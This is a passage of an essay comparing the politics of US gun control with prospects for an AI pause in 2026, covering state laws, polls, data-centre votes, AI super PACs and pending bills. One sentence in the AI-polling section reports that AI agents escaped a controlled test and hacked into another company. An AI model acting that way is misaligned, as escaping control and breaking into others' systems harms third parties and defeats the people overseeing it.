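Republicans who supported the Act also faced opposition within their party. Delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed Cornyn while he was negotiating it. When he ran again in 2026, the party nominated Ken Paxton, who had attacked him over the law. Paxton also had many other complaints about Cornyn, so nobody can say how many votes the law changed, but other Republican senators will have noticed the result.

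### State laws since 2013

State legislatures have done much more than Congress. Since the start of 2013, at least fourteen states have required checks on private sales or widened an existing requirement.

| Year passed | State | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware | Democrats |
| 2013 | New York | Democrats, except for a state senate run by Republicans and breakaway Democrats |
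| 2014 | Washington | Passed by ballot measure |
| 2015 | Oregon | Democrats |
| 2018 | Vermont | Democratic legislature, Republican governor |
| 2019 | Nevada, New Mexico | Democrats |
| 2020 | Virginia | Democrats |
| 2021 | Maryland (rifles and shotguns) | Democratic legislature, over a Republican governor's veto |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota (handguns and some rifles) | Democrats |
| 2024 | Maine (gun shows and advertised sales) | Democrats |

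Giffords' *Americans Want Stronger Gun Laws* counts 19 states and the District of Columbia that now require background checks on private gun sales. Some of those states had such laws long before Newtown.

The table includes no state where Republicans held both the governorship and the legislature. Michigan passed its background-check law, a red-flag law and new limits on domestic abusers within months of Democrats winning full control (The Trace (2024)). Nevada's voters approved checks in 2016, but the measure relied on the FBI to run them, and the FBI refused. The state's Republican attorney general declared the measure unenforceable, and it stayed that way until Democrats won the governorship and passed a replacement.

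Maine's 2024 law covers roughly the sales that Manchin-Toomey would have covered. The legislature passed it six months after the Lewiston shooting and eight years after voters rejected Question 3. This supports Mark Brewer's guess that a law limited to sales would have had a better chance, although voters have not voted on the 2024 law.

Republicans have occasionally broken with their party on guns. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, signed the 2018 law after police said they had stopped a plot to attack a school in his state. Florida's Republican legislature raised the age for buying any gun to 21 and created a red-flag law three weeks after Parkland. In both states, Republicans acted within weeks of a local shooting or reported plot, when public attention was high.

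Republican states have mostly loosened their gun laws. Giffords counts 27 that let people carry a concealed gun without a permit, 25 of which have dropped the requirement since 2015. Many also stop their cities from passing stricter laws. In 2024 the city council in Memphis, Tennessee, put three gun measures on the local ballot, including a red-flag law and a ban on semi-automatic rifles, although state law forbade all of them. Republican legislators threatened to withhold state money. Council members told The Trace that they knew the measures might not survive, and hoped the vote would send the legislature a message.

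### Gun policy in 2025 and 2026

The same split continued under Donald Trump's second presidency. In February 2025 he ordered a review of the Biden administration's gun rules, including a 2024 rule that spelled out which sellers needed a licence under the new definition of a dealer. A federal judge in Texas had already blocked that rule in several states. Kozub (2026), in *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Gun Safety*, an article for Everytown's voter guide, counted more than 30 changes in April 2026 alone by the ATF, the agency that regulates gun dealers. She wrote that they made it easier for violent criminals to get guns. Everytown campaigns for gun control, and gun-rights groups would say the old rules had mostly burdened people who obeyed the law. The president did not need Congress to make the changes.

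Democratic states tightened their gun laws. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat elected governor of Virginia in November 2025, signed a ban the next spring on selling certain semi-automatic rifles and magazines of more than 15 rounds (Mountain Media News' *Spanberger signs assault weapons ban, package of criminal justice and energy bills* (2026)). She also signed bills on home-made "ghost guns" and gun sellers' liability (WVTF's *Advocates praise Spanberger for signing new gun laws* (2026)). California added ten gun laws in September, including one that requires a four-hour safety course (CalMatters' *Newsom signs new gun control laws* (2026)). In November Massachusetts voters kept a strict 2024 law that opponents had tried to repeal (KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026)).

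Wyoming lowered its minimum age for a concealed-carry permit to 18. But its Republican governor, Mark Gordon, vetoed a bill that would have fined local police agencies up to $50,000 if their officers helped enforce federal gun laws. All 23 of the state's sheriffs opposed the bill, and so did the acting head of the federal immigration agency, who feared losing their cooperation (Wyoming Public Media's *New laws* (2026)).

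Courts also limit what the Democratic states can do. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. A state judge in Lynchburg later struck down Virginia's background-check requirement, which effectively left private sales there unchecked. In April 2026 Spanberger sent legislators an amended bill to restore the checks (Mountain Media News' *Spanberger amends, signs sweeping gun legislation reshaping Virginia’s firearm laws* (2026)). The US Justice Department warned that it would sue Virginia over any law it considered unlawful.

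### Why more commitment has not changed Congress

Polarization helped to mobilise the majority, but most of the new activists were Democrats, who were never going to vote for Republican senators. So they succeed mostly by electing Democrats, and the laws they win apply only in the states that pass them. A smaller number of committed gun-control supporters spread across both parties might have achieved more in Congress.

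The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress and of more states. Clements reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures expected Democrats to have full control of 22 state governments and Republicans 17. But *New Anti-Gun Governors May Face Significant Hurdles in Pushing Agenda* (Knighton, 2026) notes that several newly elected Democratic governors will face divided legislatures.

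The Brady Campaign's *Gun Violence Prevention Majorities Win Control of House and Senate* (2026) called for swift action, and its sister organisation wants checks on all private sales. By the morning after the election, Democrats had won 54 Senate seats, with two undecided (Ballotpedia's *Democrats win U.S. House and Senate majorities* (2026)). With 54, they would need six Republicans to reach 60 votes, and then Trump's signature. Four Republicans voted for Manchin-Toomey, and the last of them in the Senate, Susan Collins, lost her seat in Maine to a Democrat. At least ten of the fifteen Republican senators who voted for the 2022 Act will also be gone when the new Congress meets in January.

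## How much do people who favour an AI pause care about it?

More than half of Americans say slowing down AI would be good. That is a smaller majority than background checks had in 2013, and there is little evidence that people who favour a slowdown vote, write letters or give money because of that view. Pollsters have also mostly asked about a slowdown in general terms, not about a law that would halt or limit AI development.

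### What Americans say about slowing AI

AI was in the news when pollsters ran the latest surveys. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September a researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, publicly quit because he feared AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

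In an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 percent said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other 32 percent were unsure or didn't answer. Most respondents had probably heard of the idea before, since 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

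A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked instead about the speed of AI development, and 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked more broadly whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57 percent said bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

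| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Is slowing AI development a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Which matters more, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
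| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |

None of these results measures support for an AI pause. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want the government to help people who lose their jobs. Someone who told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good may have meant that the companies should do what they were already proposing, without any law.

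In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September, most people wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). An enforced slowdown is therefore the only version of an AI pause that might have majority support now.

In 2013, support was 18 points lower when Gallup asked about the Senate's background-check measure instead of the general idea. A similar drop from the 55 percent who favoured slowing AI in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would leave a bill with about 37 percent. The drop for AI may be smaller, though, because a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took no side, whereas few people told gun pollsters that they had no opinion. Some weak supporters may therefore already be missing from the 55 percent. Among people who did take a side, 81 percent favoured a slowdown.

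Democratic and Republican voters also start further apart on AI than they did on background checks, where they hardly differed in 2013. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the ABC/Post poll, 63 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society.

### What happens when the question mentions China

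Opponents of a slowdown, including President Trump, argue that it would let China gain an advantage. Polls differ on how many people this argument would persuade.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Americans preferred developing AI safely to staying ahead of the rest of the world by 73 percent to 23. AP-NORC had people rate several goals separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

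Most people in the CBS News survey wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said the US must develop AI faster than China. At least some people must have held both views.

Supporting a pause doesn't have to conflict with wanting to beat China. A treaty that slowed both countries could keep the US ahead. Someone might also think American companies are moving so fast that they could slow down and still lead. A pause that applied only to American companies would be harder to reconcile with wanting to beat China, and a campaign against it would presumably point this out to voters.

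The 73 percent is weak evidence of how such a campaign would go, because hardly anyone is against developing AI "safely and responsibly". Even companies that oppose a pause say they want that. Pollsters would learn more by asking about a specific limit on American companies and telling people that China might not accept the same limit. Support for the ballot measures on guns fell partly because opponents spent months describing drawbacks that the pollsters hadn't mentioned.

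### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

AI is low on the public's list of concerns, as it was before the events of 2026. In June 2025, Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the US. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

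Americans' worries about AI have grown since then. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, 39 percent said in September 2026 that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the question began in March, although the three-point rise is within the margin of error. The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

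Chapman University in California regularly surveys what Americans fear. In spring 2026 AI entered the survey's top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI "harming the political process" came third, just behind another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. Both ranked above climate change.

These fears had not made AI a leading election issue by November. In a Pew survey published in early October, the economy was the top midterm issue for all voters (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Three weeks later, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead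 Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration, healthcare, abortion, guns and AI.

People may fear AI without voting on it because they don't think anyone can do much about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate he uses. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He is only one driver, but few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so worried voters have no obvious candidate to support.

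An issue that few voters rank as a top priority can still have supporters who care strongly about it. Guns also ranked low in April 2013, but gun-rights supporters still had enough committed voters to worry senators. Supporters of a pause could have influence in the same way if a few percent of voters would choose a candidate based on that issue.

### Data centres at the ballot box

The nearest thing to an AI issue that moved votes in 2026 was the construction of data centres, the large buildings of computers that AI companies use to develop and run their systems. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

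AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in November, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Several candidates made them central to their campaigns, including Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa, Democrats who won the Ohio Senate race and the Texas governor's race. Politicians usually build campaigns around issues they think will win them votes.

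The "more than half" figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because CBS News asked about data centres on their own. Asking about a single issue tends to produce high figures, as it did for guns. When voters in the exit poll had to pick one issue from a list, they again put the economy first and democracy second (CBS News (2026)).

How people voted is better evidence. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. They seem similar to the voter near the Cascade Mall who supported the red-flag law but didn't change his choice for president. This evidence isn't conclusive, because in some places the Republican candidate may have opposed data centres too.

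People can also oppose data centres without supporting an AI pause. In CBS News polling earlier in the year, people who didn't want one nearby worried about the environment and local resources. Keeping a data centre out of one town doesn't slow AI if the company builds it in the next county. The two opinions are related, though, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centres. Campaigners for a pause could try to recruit the many residents annoyed by data centres.

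### Who has done anything about a pause

No national survey like Schuman and Presser's seems to have asked whether people have written to an official or given money over an AI pause, and Gallup's question on whether people would vote on guns alone seems to have no equivalent for a pause. The evidence on activism is therefore limited to a few counts.

The groups publicly campaigning for restrictions on AI are small. By mid-2026 a little over 1,000 people had reportedly committed to a march on Washington named after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. By comparison, it took about 9,000 voters to recall one state senator in Colorado. A photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes "a small group of people" supporting restrictions who held up signs outside a New York city council hearing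 on AI safety in October 2026.

Petitions have done better. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. It asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence got more than 100,000 signatures. But signing takes a minute, and the signers came from many countries, so few senators would have had many of them as voters.

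A few people have given up a great deal. The researcher who left Anthropic over his fears gave up a job at one of the most successful companies in the world, and by Hill's reasoning a sacrifice that large is strong evidence that he cares intensely. People like him may influence Congress because journalists and politicians take them seriously as witnesses, but there are far too few of them to threaten any member's seat.

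The movement for a pause has some of the weaknesses Goss found in the early gun-control movement. It offers a benefit that everyone would share, has few local chapters, and asks for a large national policy first. Some campaigners are trying to fix these weaknesses. A coalition founded in Pittsburgh in 2026 to work for an international treaty on AI has recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each. It is unclear whether union members will act because their union has joined a coalition.

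The lack of a movement for a pause doesn't show that nobody would join one. Gun-control supporters looked passive in the 1990s but had caught up with their opponents in some kinds of activism by 2017, after groups with money and volunteers began asking them to act. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the campaign for a pause has had much less time.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn people that AI could kill everyone or talk about harms they can already picture. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this with 1,063 people from online survey panels in the US on 20 and 21 October 2025.

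They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent). Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one chose the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. On average, a person saw each message about three times. This method is called maximum difference scaling. Its advantage over asking people to rate each message is that they can't say everything is very important.

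Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so exact wording seemed to matter least for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 liked it more than others did, but it still came fourth of six among them.

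Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Other psychologists have had trouble repeating the laboratory research behind the first reason. The third fits the results best. It also helps explain the effect of the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which is awkward for their argument because it affected public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

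They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 open letter and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

The test ranks messages against one another, so last place doesn't mean that warnings about extinction have no effect. Participants chose the messages they found most compelling, but nobody signed a petition or called a representative as part of the study. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Seismic Foundation, whose staff led the study, wants to mobilise the public, which gives it a reason to find out what works but also a reason to find hopeful results.

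The study also predates the warnings of 2026. In the October 2026 ABC/Post poll, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That was the smallest share for any danger in the poll, behind hacking (73 percent) and the loss of many jobs (65 percent), so the ranking of dangers still looks much the same. But a third of the public is a large group to recruit from for a movement that needs only a few percent.

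A bigger difficulty is that the most compelling messages don't point to a pause. A parent who worries about chatbots can be satisfied with an age limit, and a worker who worries about his job may want retraining or a tax on automation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about everyday harms would make AI more salient and so create demand for broader laws. It might, but Congress could also respond as it did in 2022, when it passed the gun control measures that met the least resistance and left out checks on private sales.

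### The warning from factory farming

Polls can find near-majority support for policies that hardly anyone acts on. Almost half of American adults have supported a ban on factory farming in polls, which would end the system that produces most of the country's meat. Very few of them stop buying factory-farmed meat, and no party campaigns for a ban. Other researchers who tried to repeat the result found support closer to 15 percent.

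If support for slowing AI were as soft as that, the 55 percent would shrink to less than 20. There are two reasons to expect a smaller drop. A ban on factory farming would raise the price of something most people buy every week, while a pause on more capable AI would leave people with the AI they already use. Many people also think factory farming is shameful, so they may say they support a ban to look good. They have less reason to do that with AI, because Americans are openly divided about it. In the ABC/Post poll, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally and 49 percent said it was bad.

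A pause would also have drawbacks, including lost investment and delayed medical advances. Most people haven't heard much about these, and polls on slowing AI rarely mention them.

### The senator's arithmetic, with AI in place of guns

The invented gun example of a senator with a million voters also works for AI. Based on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, roughly 550,000 of them would think a slowdown is good, 130,000 would think it is bad and 320,000 would have no opinion. These figures come from a sample of adults rather than voters, and they measure opinion on a slowdown, not a bill.

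Everything else in the table is a guess, since nobody has measured how many people would change their vote over an AI pause.

| Guess | Supporters who would switch | Opponents who would switch | Votes lost by opposing a pause | Votes lost by backing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides care a little | 1% | 1% | 5,500 | 1,300 |
| Opponents care as much as in the gun example | 1% | 15% | 5,500 | 19,500 |
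| Hardly anyone votes on AI | 0.1% | 0.1% | 550 | 130 |

If supporters and opponents are equally willing to switch their votes over the issue, the senator does better by backing a pause. Opponents would have to be about 4.2 times as willing to switch as supporters to cancel out that advantage, compared with 8.5 times in the gun example. The majority for slowing AI is smaller than the majority for background checks, so a committed minority could defeat it more easily.

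Nothing like the NRA's membership has formed to defend AI, and there is no sign yet of a committed minority of voters who would. In the ABC/Post poll, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and only 2 percent called it extremely good. Those answers took little effort to give, but strong feeling among ordinary people is at least on the side that favours slowing down.

The last row is probably closest to the truth in 2026, given how AI ranked in the midterms. In that case, backing a pause would gain the senator a net 420 votes out of a million, enough to affect only the closest race. She could ignore public opinion on the subject and follow her party, her donors or her own judgement. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome of low-salience issues.

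The figure is very sensitive to small changes in the share of supporters willing to switch. If that share rose from 0.1% to 2% and opponents stayed as they were, she would lose 11,000 votes by opposing a pause. That is more than the 8,500 she would lose by opposing background checks in the gun example, although the majority for slowing AI is 30 points smaller.

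## Would polarization give an AI pause the same fate?

A senator weighing an AI pause in 2026 has little to fear from voters on either side, since hardly anyone votes on the issue. That could change if opponents of a pause gained a committed following, as opponents of gun control did. The senator's position could also change if the parties divided over a pause as they did over guns, because party loyalty would then decide most votes in Congress whether or not the public cared much.

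### Who would fight a pause

AI companies and their investors have the most to lose from a pause. In August 2025 some of them launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants light national rules that would override state laws. Critics and reporters compared it with the NRA, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats remarks by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, that the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of taking up AI safety.

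The network spent about as much as the NRA did at its peak. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, puts the network's midterm spending at $54 million or more, and the NRA spent more than $50 million in 2016. But a rival network, Public First, which got some of its money from the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million to elect candidates who favour stricter rules, whereas the NRA never faced a richer group financed by gun makers.

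Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 of them won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. As with the NRA, this record mostly reflects the network's choice of candidates, many of whom had safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. One exception was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Leading the Future and its allies spent more than $4 million on her, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

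Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan after the group spent $8 million against him. But Public First spent $15 million for him, so things other than money may have mattered more to voters. The win also drove away some of Leading the Future's donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

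Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Senators the NRA opposed faced voters who would still be angry when the advertising stopped, whereas senators Leading the Future opposes face only advertising, which the other side can buy too. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. He would like that to be true, but the November results fit his claim.

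Money is more useful for stopping a bill, which requires only access to a few well-placed legislators. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Public First wants rules for AI companies, but its donors might also oppose a pause. Bloomberg describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. The heads of several AI companies have called for a slower pace, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that nobody knows how much oversight they would accept.

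### Workers, shareholders and patients

The people who build AI are divided over a pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The companies can't count on their staff to lobby for them, though a few endorsements aren't enough to tell what most employees think.

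Regions with many data centres might defend the industry, as mining towns defend mines. In CBS News polling from earlier in 2026, more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Yet Texas and Ohio, two of the main states where companies are building them, elected candidates who had campaigned against data centres. A mine employs people who will vote to keep it open, whereas Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that members of focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

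Shareholders are a much larger group. On the Thursday after the midterms, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent and the chip maker Nvidia fell 9.3 percent, as investors worried that Democrats would slow the industry down (NDTV, *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*). Many Americans own such shares through retirement funds, and a pause might cost them more than a background check costs a gun owner. But a fund's members rarely know what it holds. If the market fell, they would probably blame whoever was in power rather than form a lasting movement for AI.

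None of these groups has a shared identity like the one the NRA encouraged among gun owners. Many people use chatbots, but few would consider that part of their identity. Some investors and engineers call themselves accelerationists and treat faster AI as a cause, but there are too few of them to worry a senator.

Patients may be the most likely source of intense opposition to a pause. After Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for one, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Patients have organised effectively before. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists changed how the US government tests drugs, although they were few and most of the public disliked them. No similar patient group has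 formed to oppose a pause.

### Are opponents of data centres the committed voters?

With AI, more of the committed voters may be on the side that wants restrictions. According to Mills, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. Opposition to data centres held up much better at the ballot box than support for background checks did, perhaps because rejecting a data centre leaves a town as it is.

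The places that restricted data centres also included both Democratic and Republican areas. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there wasn't "much of a difference" between them in how people voted.

It is harder to tell whether data centres changed anyone's vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But when Buchanan's firm asked voters what had driven their vote, AI came last among the options, at 1 percent.

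Asking about one issue alone probably inflated the NBC figures, as in the gun polls. The 1 percent better measures intensity, and it is not negligible, since the NRA's spokesman gave a similar figure for guns. But if most of those AI voters were Democrats already, they gave no senator a reason to change position.

Most opponents of data centres have complaints that a pause wouldn't address. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company that built quieter data centres, paid for its own power and used less water could satisfy many of these people without slowing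 its research.

Even so, politicians can connect the two issues. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause on AI development.

### Where the parties stood in December 2026

President Trump opposes measures that might slow the AI industry. He has dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), and has encouraged companies to police themselves. In September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. His administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and an order he signed in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

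Many Republicans disagree with him. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW in September that they took the risks of AI seriously, though that is far from voting for a pause. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has pushed for tougher rules, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has joined Sanders in calling for more oversight (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

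Democrats are more willing to restrict AI, but they don't agree on a pause. Ansari wants one. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who led the push for universal background checks in 2016, wants regulation "that allows the research to continue" (*The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*). Some Democrats backed by Leading the Future talk about protecting American competitiveness.

The bills before Congress, or promised for the next one, range from a ban to an emergency power. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

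| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks; pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place; up to 20 years in prison for violations |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist |
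| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut their systems down; let the government order a shutdown after certain catastrophes |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |

Only the Sanders-Casar bill would clearly impose an AI pause, and neither chamber has voted on it. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Senate has voted on two related matters. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. These votes show that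 AI companies can't count on Republican senators for everything they want, but not how many of them would vote to slow AI.

On AI, the parties in Congress therefore look more like they did on guns in 1993 than in 2013. Each has a sizeable minority that disagrees with most of the party, and some bills have sponsors from both. A new House caucus on AI safety has two Democratic chairs and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas.

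### How polarization could block a pause

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them voted for a pause, they would need some Republican votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
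| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 of 44 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 of at least 173 | 18% |

Nine percent of Republican senators voted for the Manchin-Toomey amendment in 2013. A pause as polarized as background checks were then could just survive a filibuster in the new Senate, but Trump would presumably veto it. If 31 percent of Republicans supported it, the share that voted for the 2022 gun law, it could survive the veto too. This assumes that no Democrat votes no, and Murphy's position shows how unlikely that is. Each Democrat who defects would have to be replaced by another Republican.

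Republican voters would probably become less favourable to a pause if it became a Democratic cause. In September, about half of them thought AI was developing too fast. In 2013, Republican support was 24 points lower for the background-check bill than for the idea of background checks. A similar drop would leave about a quarter of Republicans supporting a pause, and their senators would hear mostly from the rest.

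The midterms make this more likely. Democrats won while campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires, which gives them a reason to continue. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates to Republicans by 48 percent to 25. A Republican who hasn't thought much about AI could easily conclude that concern about it is a Democratic position.

### How polarization could help

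On guns, polarization also helped mobilise supporters, as the letters to four newspapers showed, and it may be starting to do so on AI. When Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded within a day by calling for legislation. Several likely candidates for the 2028 Democratic presidential nomination have since published plans for AI. A party that adopts an issue brings volunteers and money to it, and its candidates have to compete for activists' approval.

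Some campaigners welcome polarization because they would much rather have half the country committed to their side than a broad but indifferent majority. With that support, they think a disaster or a strong election result could be enough to win a pause. Others fear that half the country could sustain a movement without ever being enough to win.

The history of gun control supports the more worried campaigners. Polarized gun-control supporters won background-check laws in fourteen states but only a modest law in Congress. A state background-check law does some good even if neighboring states have none. But if California paused AI development and Texas didn't, companies could move much of the work to Texas. A pause therefore needs national, and ideally international, action, and polarization does the most damage in Washington.

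One party could pass a pause alone if it held both houses and the presidency and was willing to end the filibuster. Democrats held both houses and the presidency in 2021, but two of their own senators refused to weaken the filibuster. The party can't meet all three conditions before January 2029. Coxon said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and 2029 is late for anyone who shares that fear.

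### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

The Constitution protects a right to own guns, but nobody has an established right to train a more capable AI model. Companies would still sue over a pause. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in March that a law "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". But a company's lawsuit doesn't make millions of people feel that the government is taking away their constitutional rights.

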